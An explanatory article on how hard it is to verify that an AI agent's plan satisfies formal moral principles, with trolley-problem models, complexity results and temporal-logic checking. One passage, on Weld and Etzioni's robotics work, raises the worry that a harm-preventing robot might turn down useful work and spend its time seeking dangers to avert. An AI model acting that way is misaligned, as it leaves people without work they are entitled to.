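# How hard it is to verify that an AI agent's plan satisfies moral constraints

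## What does it mean to check a plan, and what does "hard" mean?

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to build moral standards into autonomous systems. One of its problems is checking plans. An agent, such as a household robot or a piece of software, proposes a sequence of actions, and someone has to decide whether a moral principle permits it. A sequence is harder to judge than a single action because steps that each look harmless may do damage together. A plan may also include a step that looks bad alone but leads to a much better outcome later.

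Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), turned six moral principles into exact tests on plans and worked out how much computation each test can require. A journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, followed in 2020. Checking a plan against a rule that forbids certain kinds of action takes one pass through the plan. Checking it against "do no harm" is coNP-complete, as is checking it against the doctrine of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. The utilitarian test, which compares the plan's outcome with every outcome the agent could have reached, is PSPACE-complete. The terms "coNP-complete" and "PSPACE-complete" come from complexity theory, and the plans come from automated planning, so both fields need some introduction.

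### The planning task

A planning task is a compact description of a world. Lindner and colleagues write it as Π = ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩. V is a finite set of variables, each with a finite list of possible values. A fact pairs a variable with one value, such as lever=r, and a state gives every variable a value. A is the set of actions, s₀ is the starting state, and s⋆ is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end; the other variables can take any value. The format extends SAS+, a standard planning language. Bäckström and Nebel (1995) analyzed the complexity of SAS+ in detail in *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning*.

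Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can act, and a list of effects. An effect can be conditional, such as "if the lever points right, it now points left". Exogenous events are changes that happen without the agent, at fixed times, whenever their preconditions hold. At each step the agent's action comes first, then any event due at that moment. If the agent runs out of actions before the last event, the remaining steps are filled with an empty action that changes nothing. A sequence of actions counts as a plan if each action's precondition holds when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end.

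To add moral information to this description, Lindner and colleagues define a function u that gives every action and every fact a number, which is negative if it is bad, zero if it is indifferent, and positive if it is good. The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of u over all facts in the final state. This sum excludes the values of the actions, which need not agree with the values of the facts; a modeller may call an action bad even if all its effects are good. Harm that occurs during the plan but is gone by the end doesn't count either, unless the modeller adds a variable that records it permanently.

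Some of the moral tests depend on what would have happened if the agent had left out part of the plan. In these tests, an action whose precondition fails is skipped, and the rest of the sequence still runs. For example, if "unlock the door" is removed from a plan whose next step is "open the door", the precondition for opening the door no longer holds. Under the ordinary rule, the whole sequence would then be inapplicable, and there would be nothing to compare.

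### The trolley, step by step

In the classical trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Lindner and colleagues model this with four variables: *man* (the one person), *men* (the five, who live or die together), *tram* and *lever*. The agent has one real action, *pull*, which has no precondition and flips the lever. One event, *advance*, happens at times 1 and 2. If the tram is at the start, *advance* moves it onto whichever track the lever selects. If the tram is on a track, *advance* kills whoever is there. The goal is men=alive.

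The five are worth 5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man is worth 1 alive and −1 dead. Everything else, including the act of pulling, has value 0.

| Moment | With *pull* | Without *pull* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | tram=start, lever=r, everyone alive | the same |
| Agent's first step | lever=l | lever=r |
| *advance* at time 1 | tram=l | tram=r |
| *advance* at time 2 | man=dead | men=dead |
| Value of the final state | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

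A pull one step later would come too late, because the tram would already be on the right-hand track. Doing nothing leaves the five dead, so it misses the goal and is not strictly a plan. Lindner and colleagues still call it "the empty plan" and judge it like the others, which makes sense because most people want to compare the pull with inaction.

The footbridge case replaces the lever with a large man on a bridge over the track, and it needs only two variables. The action *push* requires man=onBridge and makes it man=deadOnTrack. The event *advance* happens once, at time 1, and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1, while the survival of the five is again worth 5 and their death −5. The final value is 5 − 1 = 4 with the push and 1 − 5 = −4 without it.

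So the two dilemmas have identical totals, and anyone who looks only at final values must treat them alike, though many people don't. The models differ in two ways. First, *push* has the value −1 where *pull* has 0. Lindner and colleagues do not derive the −1 but assume that pushing is bad in itself. Second, the causal structure is different, since in the footbridge model the five survive only because the man is no longer on the bridge. A computer can detect that kind of dependence, but it cannot tell whether −1 was the right number, and every verdict on a plan is relative to the model.

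### Size and growth

A person can check a one-action plan by hand, but complexity theory is about how the work grows as the input gets longer. The input here is the written description of the variables, actions, values and plan. The number of possible states is usually far larger than the length of that description. The classical trolley task has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states, while a task with thirty yes-or-no variables, which still fit on a page, has more than a billion.

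Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains growth with a salad bar. A customer who rates each ingredient alone and takes the ones she likes needs one trip along the counter, so 1,000 ingredients cost 1,000 looks. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, both delicious, are awful together. If she wants the best combination and tries them all, n ingredients give her 2ⁿ − 1 salads to imagine. With 30 ingredients, at one salad a second, that takes about 34 years. A faster imagination only postpones the trouble: at a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke has 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

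The first customer's effort grows in proportion to n, while the second customer's grows exponentially. Theorists call growth polynomial if it is proportional to n, n², n³ or any other fixed power of n, and they treat problems with polynomial algorithms as tractable. This test of tractability is rough, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless in practice, but it has worked well as a first way to sort problems.

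### Four classes of question

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. One example is whether two numbers have a common divisor above 1. Euclid's method answers this by repeated division, using at most about five divisions per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory*. Simulating a given plan also takes polynomial time, since it involves only applying each action, applying the events, and reading off the final state.

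NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a witness, meaning evidence that one can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of asking whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, but it is easy to check a given list of 300 names by looking up its 44,850 pairs.

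Suppose the question is instead whether the network is free of such groups. The 300 names are now a witness for the answer "no". A "yes" has to rule out every possible group, and there is no obvious short piece of evidence for that. Questions of this kind make up coNP. The claim that a plan causes no avoidable harm has the same asymmetry, because one good counterexample disproves it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The typical example here is deciding whether a planning task has any plan at all. Suppose there are 30 switches, all off, and the goal is to have them all on. Each switch has one action, which turns it on and turns all the lower switches off. The action is available only when its own switch is off and all the lower ones are on. The switches then work as a binary counter, and the only way to reach the goal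 is to go through every setting, which takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps. The plan is too long to serve as a short witness, even though the task is small. But a program searching for the plan needs to remember only the current setting and a step count. Helmert and Röger (2025) use this fact in *Computational Complexity of Planning* to show that plan existence is in PSPACE. Their procedure repeatedly guesses an action, applies it and forgets the old state. A 1970 theorem by Walter Savitch shows that the guessing can be eliminated while keeping the memory polynomial.

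### Reductions and completeness

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions, which are fast translations of any instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. Helmert and Röger use one to show that deciding whether a task has a plan that costs at most K is at least as hard as deciding whether it has a plan at all. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, because any loop can be cut out. A task with k yes-or-no variables has 2ᵏ states, so if it has any plan, it has one with at most 2ᵏ − 1 steps. If K is that number times the cost of the most expensive action, the two questions have the same answer.

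A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" can be set so that every clause holds. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, including the search for 300 mutual friends.

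Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. In the version of the proof that Helmert and Röger teach, a planning task simulates an arbitrary computer with limited memory. Variables record the machine's internal state, the position of its reading head and the content of each memory cell. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a set of actions, and the goal is reached when the machine accepts its input. A fast general planner could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

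### How firm "hard" is

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and these lie inside PSPACE. *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2014) explains that the last step holds because a machine can visit only polynomially many memory cells in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that the larger classes contain problems the smaller ones don't, so calling a test "intractable" assumes that they do. The coNP-complete tests have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and the PSPACE-complete ones have none unless P = PSPACE.

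As of 3 December 2026, P versus NP was still open. Fortnow wrote that day that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is just as convinced that P ≠ NP but much more hopeful about a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% after AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt a proof was "not far".

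Textbooks long said that NP-complete problems also probably need fully exponential time, an assumption known for 3-SAT as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. That is still far from polynomial time, and the method may not be practical. OpenAI found a similar algorithm at about the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a size too large for any computer's memory.

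These classifications also describe only the worst case. A completeness result covers an infinite family of inputs and implies, if the conjectures are right, that no fast procedure is correct on all of them. The inputs on which a fast procedure fails may or may not include the plans that a delivery robot produces. Fortnow points out that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that P = NP could come with an algorithm too slow to run. To find out whether a particular plan can be checked quickly, one has to try.

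### Judging, finding and certifying

Checking whether an agent behaves morally can mean three different tasks, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

Judging takes the task, the moral values and a finished plan as input, and outputs yes or no for a chosen principle. The coNP and PSPACE results of Lindner and colleagues are about judging. Because the plan is part of the input, "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the plan as well, and a plan of a billion steps is a large input whichever principle is checked.

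Finding means producing a permissible plan from the task alone, or determining that none exists. This is PSPACE-complete even if no fact or action in the model is bad and the moral condition is just that no action be bad in itself, because the problem is then ordinary planning. Finding can be far harder than judging, since one can check a plan for forbidden actions by reading it but may have to search an exponential number of states to find a plan without them. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg under Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018) compared several ways of generating plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle.

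Certification applies to a policy, a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. A fixed plan in a predictable world leads to one course of events, but a policy that reacts to thirty yes-or-no observations can lead to more than a billion, and certification has to cover even those that never occur in testing. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) distinguishes between building a compliant system and certifying one. Its logical framework can be used to construct a new system or to verify an existing one by adding a layer on top.

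According to results that Helmert and Röger collect, planning with policies is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, when actions have several possible outcomes and the agent can see which one occurred. Because EXP is provably larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this kind of planning, even if P equals NP.

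## How are moral principles turned into tests on a plan?

The simplest way to judge a plan would be to judge each action separately and pass the plan if every action passes, but this can reject beneficial plans and miss delayed harm. A utilitarian using this method would forbid even a surgeon's first cut, because the cut does harm before the operation does any good. As an example of delayed harm, Benninger describes pulling a railway lever. The immediate effect is only that the lever changes position, and the death happens later, when the trolley arrives.

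Lindner and colleagues therefore define permissibility for whole plans. Only one of their six principles, the deontological one, applies to actions individually. The other five depend on the plan's final state and on how things would have ended otherwise.

### The definitions

Let the plan be π = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ₋₁⟩ and its final state sₙ, with the values u from the planning task.

Under the deontological principle, a plan π is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself, that is, if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ. The plan's consequences don't matter.

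Under the utilitarian principle, π is permissible if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′, so nothing the agent could have done ends better. Only states reached after all exogenous events have run can count as reachable. At the start of the trolley case everyone is alive, which is worth 6, and no plan could match that if the initial state counted. The comparison also includes states in which the agent's goal fails, so a plan can achieve its goal and still be impermissible if giving up the goal would have done more good.

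The do-no-harm principle uses a counterfactual definition of harm, under which an agent causes a harm if it would not have happened without the agent's action. A plan is therefore permissible only if every harmful fact in its final state, sₙ, also holds at the end of every subplan, meaning the plan with some combination of actions left out. Doing nothing always passes because there are no actions to leave out.

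A test for harm must compare a plan with its subplans, which leave out some of its actions, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a gate beside a busy road is open at the start, and a robot closes it and later opens it again. The gate ends as it began, so the plan does no harm compared with inaction. But the robot's last action, reopening the gate, does harm. The full plan fails the test because the subplan that closes the gate without reopening it leaves the gate shut.

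The Asimovian principle takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. A plan is permissible under it if every harmful fact in sₙ would also hold at the end of every alternative plan. The alternatives must include action sequences that miss the agent's goal. Otherwise pulling the lever would pass, because every sequence that saves the five kills the man. Lindner and colleagues' procedure for this test includes such sequences, because it drops the original goal and searches for any way to end without the harm.

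Under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, a plan is permissible if no harmful fact in sₙ is a means to one of the agent's goals. Harm as a side effect is acceptable.

The principle of double effect combines several of these tests. A plan is permissible if it meets all five conditions:

1. It is permissible under the deontological principle.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
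4. It is permissible under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.
5. u(sₙ) > 0, so the good in the final state outweighs the bad.

The last condition resembles utilitarianism but is weaker, since the outcome has to be good on balance but need not be the best available.

### Deleting effects to find the means

Lindner and colleagues test whether a fact is a means to a goal by deleting effects while leaving the actions in place. A fact is a means to a goal fact if the goal fact holds at the end of the plan but would fail if the first fact were removed from the effects of at least one set of the plan's actions.

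In the footbridge case, *push* has the effect man=deadOnTrack. Without that effect, the man is still on the bridge when the trolley comes, the five die, and the goal men=alive fails, so his death is a means to that goal. In the lever case, the death of the man on the side track is a side effect, because the trolley is no longer heading towards the five and they survive whether or not he dies.

Deleting a fact to test whether it matters is harder when several actions produce it. Suppose a plan is to switch on a lamp and light a candle so that someone can see an object in a dark room. If one deletes the illumination from only one action, the other still lights the room, and illumination seems irrelevant to seeing. One has to delete it from both. But deleting an effect everywhere doesn't work for a toggle switch. If a plan presses the switch twice, the light ends as it started, and deleting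 both presses gives the same result, while deleting only one changes it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the definition has to cover every subset of the places where the effect occurs.

### The verdicts

The table applies all six principles to the two trolley plans and to inaction, which gets the same verdict in both dilemmas.

| Principle | *pull* (lever) | *push* (footbridge) | Doing nothing |
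|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

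Lindner and colleagues do not discuss inaction under the last two principles, but the verdicts follow from the definitions. If the agent does nothing, it does not reach its goal, so no harm can have been a means to that goal. The final value is −4, which violates the last condition of double effect.

Under the Asimovian principle, the agent has no permissible option in either dilemma, because each death is avoidable on its own and the principle has no rule for weighing one death against another. The deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles give the same verdicts in every column, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the reasons differ. Pushing the man is wrong under the deontological principle because pushing is a bad kind of act, and wrong under the do-no-instrumental-harm principle because his death is what saves the five. A system explaining its verdict to a person would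 therefore give a different explanation under each principle, and could give both under double effect.

### How the principles relate

Every plan that is permissible under the Asimovian principle is also permissible under do-no-harm. If an Asimovian-permissible plan ends without any harmful fact, it satisfies do-no-harm. If it ends with a harmful fact, then by definition no alternative plan ends without that fact. Every subplan is one of these alternatives, since skipping an action amounts to performing an empty action, so no subplan ends without the harmful fact either, which is what do-no-harm requires. The converse is false, because inaction in the trolley case is permissible under do-no-harm but not under the Asimovian principle.

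A plan can pass do-no-harm and still fail do-no-instrumental-harm, even though a ban on all avoidable harm seems to cover harm used as a means. Lindner and colleagues construct an example with three yes-or-no variables, *p*, *h* and *g*, all false at the start. The harmful fact is that *h* is true, and the goal is that *g* is true. The plan's only action, a₀, makes *p* and *h* true. An exogenous event then makes *g* true if *p* and *h* have the same value, and makes *h* true in any case.

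| Run | *p* and *h* before the event | *g* at the end | *h* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan as it stands | true, true | true | true |
| a₀ without its effect on *h* | true, false | false | true |
| No a₀ at all | false, false | true | true |

Deleting the effect on *h* makes the goal fail, so the harm counts as a means and the plan is impermissible under do-no-instrumental-harm. The plan is permissible under do-no-harm, however, because the event would cause the harm even without the action.

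The example is valid, but one can read it as an objection to the definition of "means". The same goal and the same harm come about if the agent does nothing, so it would be odd to accuse it of using the harm to reach the goal. The definition leads to this accusation because deleting a single effect creates a situation, with *p* true and *h* false, that the agent could not have brought about by leaving out actions.

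### Harm compared with the starting state

Weld and Etzioni (1994) had formalised harm for planners much earlier, with a different baseline, in *The First Law of Robotics*. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint. The constraint *dont-disturb(C)* requires that anything satisfying condition C at the start still satisfies it after every step. The constraint *restore(C)* requires this only at the end of the plan, so a robot may open drawers as long as it closes them again. The agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by violating *dont-disturb*, but must carry out an order even if doing so violates *restore*.

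Harm that existed at the start doesn't violate either constraint. For example, if the agent must keep someone's files private and one of them is already public, the agent has no duty to protect that file. This makes the constraints easy to combine, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies any set of them.

In the gate example, reopening the gate violates neither of Weld and Etzioni's constraints, because the gate was open at the start, but it does violate Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle. If the gate starts shut and the robot opens it, passes through and shuts it again, the plan violates *dont-disturb*, but do-no-harm allows it because no harm remains at the end.

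Philosophers disagree about the same choice of baseline. On a temporal account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On a counterfactual account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they would have been if the event had not happened. In a doctoral thesis, Unruh defends the temporal account as part of a hybrid view but grants that the counterfactual account is much more prominent.

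Weld and Etzioni left the second half of Asimov's law, which covers inaction, as an open problem. They thought people would be extremely annoyed by a robot that kept preventing them from harming themselves. They also worried that such a robot might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to avert. The Asimovian principle of 2019 defines that half of the law but does not remove the worry, because any plan that leaves in place a harmful fact the agent could have ended, anywhere in the model, is impermissible, whatever the plan was for.

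### Intentions and causes in HERA

HERA, a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is the direct predecessor of the tests on plans. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe a situation by a causal agency model. The model lists the available actions, their possible consequences and the intentions attached to each action. A set of equations determines which consequences follow from which actions. Every option is a single action, so the model has no sequences of steps.

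HERA's version of double effect has the same five conditions but uses causes instead of deleted effects. One fact is a "but-for" cause of another if both hold and the other would not have held without it. In one example, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The false belief is worth −1 and his health 5, so the lie is permissible on utilitarian grounds. It is impermissible under double effect because the false belief causes him to exercise. A modeller who thinks lying is bad in itself can assign the −1 to the action instead, and the lie then fails the condition on bad actions.

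In a second example, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard, and the crew can save three by throwing the biggest person overboard. HERA's double-effect test permits this, which is a less comfortable result. The man would have drowned anyway, so throwing him into the sea is not a but-for cause of his death. Similarly, the do-no-harm test for plans never counts a harm against a plan if that harm occurs in every subplan.

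The library treats inaction differently from the later paper. Refraining has no direct consequences in a causal agency model, and HERA's table of verdicts marks double effect as not applicable to refraining. Its developers also name as limits that someone has to build each model by hand and that the models contain no persons. HERA therefore cannot represent cases where the people harmed are also the people compensated.

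### Double effect in a modal logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised double effect in a modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends or ought to do. Their test covers one action α at time t, with effects up to a horizon H. The action must not be forbidden. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. The benefits must exceed a threshold γ:

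Σ (from y = t+1 to H) [ Σ μ(f, y) over facts f that α starts − Σ μ(f, y) over facts f that α ends ] > γ

Here μ(f, y) is the value of fact f at time y. A harm that lasts ten steps therefore weighs more than one that lasts one step, and a harm that ends before the horizon still counts.

They state a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but do not formalise it because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. In their simulations, two people stand on the main track, each death is worth −1 and γ is 0.5. Switching the trolley passes, but pushing a man in front of it fails, only because his death is a means. Their model has no rule against pushing, whereas in Lindner and colleagues' footbridge model *push* also fails because it is bad in itself.

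Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a harm is the means to a benefit by removing from the description everything that mentions the entities involved in the harm, then checking whether the benefit still follows. For example, if a stone breaks a window, removing the stone leaves the window whole. They concede that the method is imperfect. When a bat hits a window, the entities involved include the window itself, so removing them also removes the object that would have broken.

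They sketched a simpler rule for planners, based on the order of the actions. An effect is a means to a later effect if it is a precondition of some action that comes before the action producing the later effect. Lindner and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob, then serves Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him, and the robot serves him before Alice, so the rule absurdly makes Bob's wish a means to Alice's having tea. If one deletes Bob's wish from the effects of the announcement, the robot skips Bob and Alice still gets her tea. The deletion test therefore gives the right answer, and this case led Lindner and colleagues to adopt it.

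### Do the definitions fit the moral theories?

A moral philosopher would find a good deal missing from the six definitions. The most obvious gap is that only the final state counts. A robot that frightens a patient into taking her pills and then calms her down passes do-no-harm, because she is no longer afraid at the end. Lindner and colleagues reply that the modeller can add a fact that permanently records the harm. The plan then fails because the final state includes a record of the fright that would be absent if the frightening step were removed. With such facts, their definition can reproduce Weld and Etzioni's stricter constraint. The reply is sound, but the modeller has to think of each harm in advance.

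Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, also use added facts, but to record whether the agent produced a harm. In their simpler do-no-harm test, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. They model the trolley case so that the one man's death is a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it impermissible. In the 2019 model, the death is an effect of the trolley's movement, so the simpler test would miss it because of the same problem of late harm.

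Another solution is to judge the whole history of a plan. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write values as formulas of linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a language for statements such as "never p" or "q until r" about a finite sequence of states. "The patient is never frightened" can then be written as a value without extra facts. The values come in ranked groups, and a lower group matters only if two plans tie on all the higher ones. This ranks the plans, so an agent that cannot satisfy all its values still has a best option, which the Asimovian principle does not offer in the trolley case.

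Intention is harder to test. In the double-effect test for plans, the agent's intention is simply its goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Under double effect, only the other one acts permissibly, even though both have the same options and the same values. One also cannot infer intentions from values, since most people would value a million dollars highly without intending to win it.

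Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat a classical planner's goal as its intention, because the planner receives the goal explicitly and searches for nothing else. This simplification is reasonable for a classical planner, but much less reasonable for a system whose goal an outside observer has to guess. They consider the test impossible to apply to a complete black box.

The deontological principle is the most simplified of the six. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes deontological theories as judging actions by their intrinsic value, or by the agent's intentions or means. The formal principle keeps only the intrinsic value, as one number per action, so it gives the same value to pushing a man off a bridge and pushing him out of the path of a car. A modeller can split *push* into two actions with different preconditions and values, but then the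 modeller has done the moral reasoning and the test only looks up the result. In 2018 Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised a richer deontological principle, Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. They needed models that represent the people affected, and they pointed out one of Kant's own cases that their system could not handle satisfactorily.

Turning double effect into a test also changes what it establishes. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, states the classic principle as a limited defence. If the agent does not intend an evil and the good effects are proportionate to it, the action is not wrong on account of that evil. It may still be wrong for another reason, such as a broken promise. In the formal version, a plan that meets the five conditions is permissible outright, so the model must already include every other reason the plan might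 be wrong.

The formal stand-in for proportionality, u(sₙ) > 0, is flawed because it adds up the values of all facts in the final state, including those the plan doesn't affect. Suppose a trolley is heading for one person, and pulling the lever would save him by killing five on the side track. The total is 1 − 5 = −4, and the plan fails, as it should. But if the model also includes ten people who are safe at home, worth 10 together, the total becomes 6 and the plan passes all five conditions. The utilitarian test doesn't have this problem, because the ten are alive in every outcome and cancel out. HERA avoids it by counting only what the action causes. In the version for plans, the modeller has to avoid it by assigning the value 0 to everything the agent cannot affect.

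The means test is sensitive to detail in a similar way. In the footbridge model, *push* puts the man on the track and kills him in one effect, man=deadOnTrack. A more careful modeller might separate the two, so that *push* puts him on the track and the trolley then kills him. His being on the track, which is not a harmful fact, now saves the five, and his death is no longer an effect of any action in the plan. Deleting his death therefore changes nothing, so it counts as a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, since one can nearly always describe an intended act so finely that the harm falls outside it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's cruder method gets this case right, because removing the man altogether leaves nothing to stop the trolley. Under the deletion test, double effect forbids the push in the more careful model only because the modeller gave pushing a value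 of −1, and would permit it if that value were 0.

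## Which moral constraints can be checked quickly?

A moral constraint is quick to check when one simulation of the plan is enough to decide whether the plan satisfies it. The simulation takes polynomial time and produces a trace, which is the sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ and the action taken at each step. Any property that can be computed quickly from the trace is therefore quick to check.

Checking a plan against a list of forbidden actions doesn't require computing the states the plan passes through. Lindner and colleagues check their deontological principle by looking up the value of each action in the plan, which takes time proportional to the plan's length. Checking a threshold on the final state's value, such as u(sₙ) > 0, requires simulating the plan and then doing one addition per variable. This works only if the threshold is fixed in advance. One simulation isn't enough to check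 whether the final value matches the best the agent could have achieved.

Four of the five conditions of double effect are also quick to check. The first is a list of forbidden actions, the second and third concern only the values of the goal facts, and the fifth is a threshold. Only the fourth, that no harm is a means to the goal, is coNP-complete to check. A checker can therefore test the other four first and check the fourth only for plans that pass them. For example, the footbridge push fails the first condition because its value is −1, so the checker doesn't have to work out whether the man's death was a means to the goal.

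### Rules about the whole course of a plan

Lists and thresholds ignore the states in between. LTLf, the language in which Grandi and colleagues write moral values, covers those too. A formula φ is either a fact p or a combination of smaller formulas:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", while X means "next" and U means "until". Each formula is true or false at each position of the trace. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define the two temporal operators as follows:

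- X φ holds at position i if i is not the last position and φ holds at i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ holds at i if φ₂ holds at some position j, with j ≥ i, and φ₁ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a rule if the rule's formula holds at position 0. Most rules use two abbreviations. F φ means "eventually φ" and is short for true U φ, while G φ means "always φ" and is short for ¬F¬φ. For example, "The patient is never frightened" is written as G ¬frightened.

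On a finite trace, both FG φ and GF φ mean only that φ holds in the last state, so conditions on the final state are a special case of LTLf. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker) also lets formulas mention actions, so G ¬do(robot, push) forbids the robot from pushing anyone. The same language can therefore express constraints on both acts and outcomes.

### Filling in the table

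Roşu and Havelund (2001), in *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae*, gave a fast way to evaluate such formulas. They wanted to test NASA software by checking recorded runs of a program, but the method works equally well on the simulated run of a plan. It fills in a table with one row for each state and one column for each subformula, meaning each part of the rule that is itself a formula. The work starts at the last state and goes backwards. Within a row, smaller subformulas come first, and each entry follows from entries already in the table:

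- X φ takes the value of φ in the next state's row.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true if φ₂ is true in this row, or if φ₁ is true in this row and φ₁ U φ₂ is true in the next.
- F φ is true if φ is true in this row or F φ is true in the next.
- G φ is true if φ is true in this row and G φ is true in the next.

The last state has no next row, so under the standard definition of LTLf, X φ is false there, φ₁ U φ₂ has the same value as φ₂, and F φ and G φ have the same value as φ.

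A robot finds a gate open, shuts it and later opens it again. The rule is that whenever the gate is open, it is shut at some later point, written as G(open → F shut). One fills in this table from the bottom row up and from left to right.

| State | open | shut | F shut | open → F shut | G(open → F shut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | true | false | true | true | false |
| s₁ | false | true | true | true | false |
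| s₂ | true | false | false | false | false |

The verdict is the entry for the whole rule at s₀. It is false, because nobody shuts the gate after the robot reopens it.

With n states and m subformulas, the table has n × m entries, and each takes a constant amount of work. A trace of 10,000 states and a rule with 20 subformulas need 200,000 entries, which a computer fills in almost at once. The program needs to store only two rows at a time, or 2m bits. Roşu and Havelund saw the backward direction as a serious drawback, because a monitor that starts from the end of a trace cannot warn anyone while the program is still running. This doesn't matter for a plan, because the simulation is complete before the agent acts.

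The work also divides well among many processors. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012) proves this for LTL on finite traces, and for versions with operators about the past and with limits such as "within ten steps". *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (2013) extends the result to a richer logic of timed rules. It also shows that if formulas may use "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), the problem becomes P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in P. Extra processors then probably help much less, but the check still takes polynomial time.

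### The hospital robot

Grandi and colleagues illustrate their approach with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can *ask* the person to move, which works but causes a delay. It can sound an air *horn*, which clears the way at once but annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Once the way is clear, it can *move* to its destination.

The robot's most important value is never to do anything dangerous, written G ¬dangerous. Its second is never to annoy anyone, written G ¬annoyed. It also has two desires, to reach its destination and to reach it without delay. When the robot is far from the operating theatre, its two possible plans compare as follows.

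| Formula | *ask*, *move* | *horn*, *move* |
|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | satisfied | satisfied |
| Never annoying | satisfied | violated |
| Reaches the destination | satisfied | satisfied |
| Reaches it without delay | violated | satisfied |

The comparison depends on the first rank where the plans satisfy different formulas. One plan is better if, at that rank, it satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more. If each satisfies a formula the other doesn't, the plans are incomparable. A variant counts the satisfied formulas instead, so it can always compare two plans.

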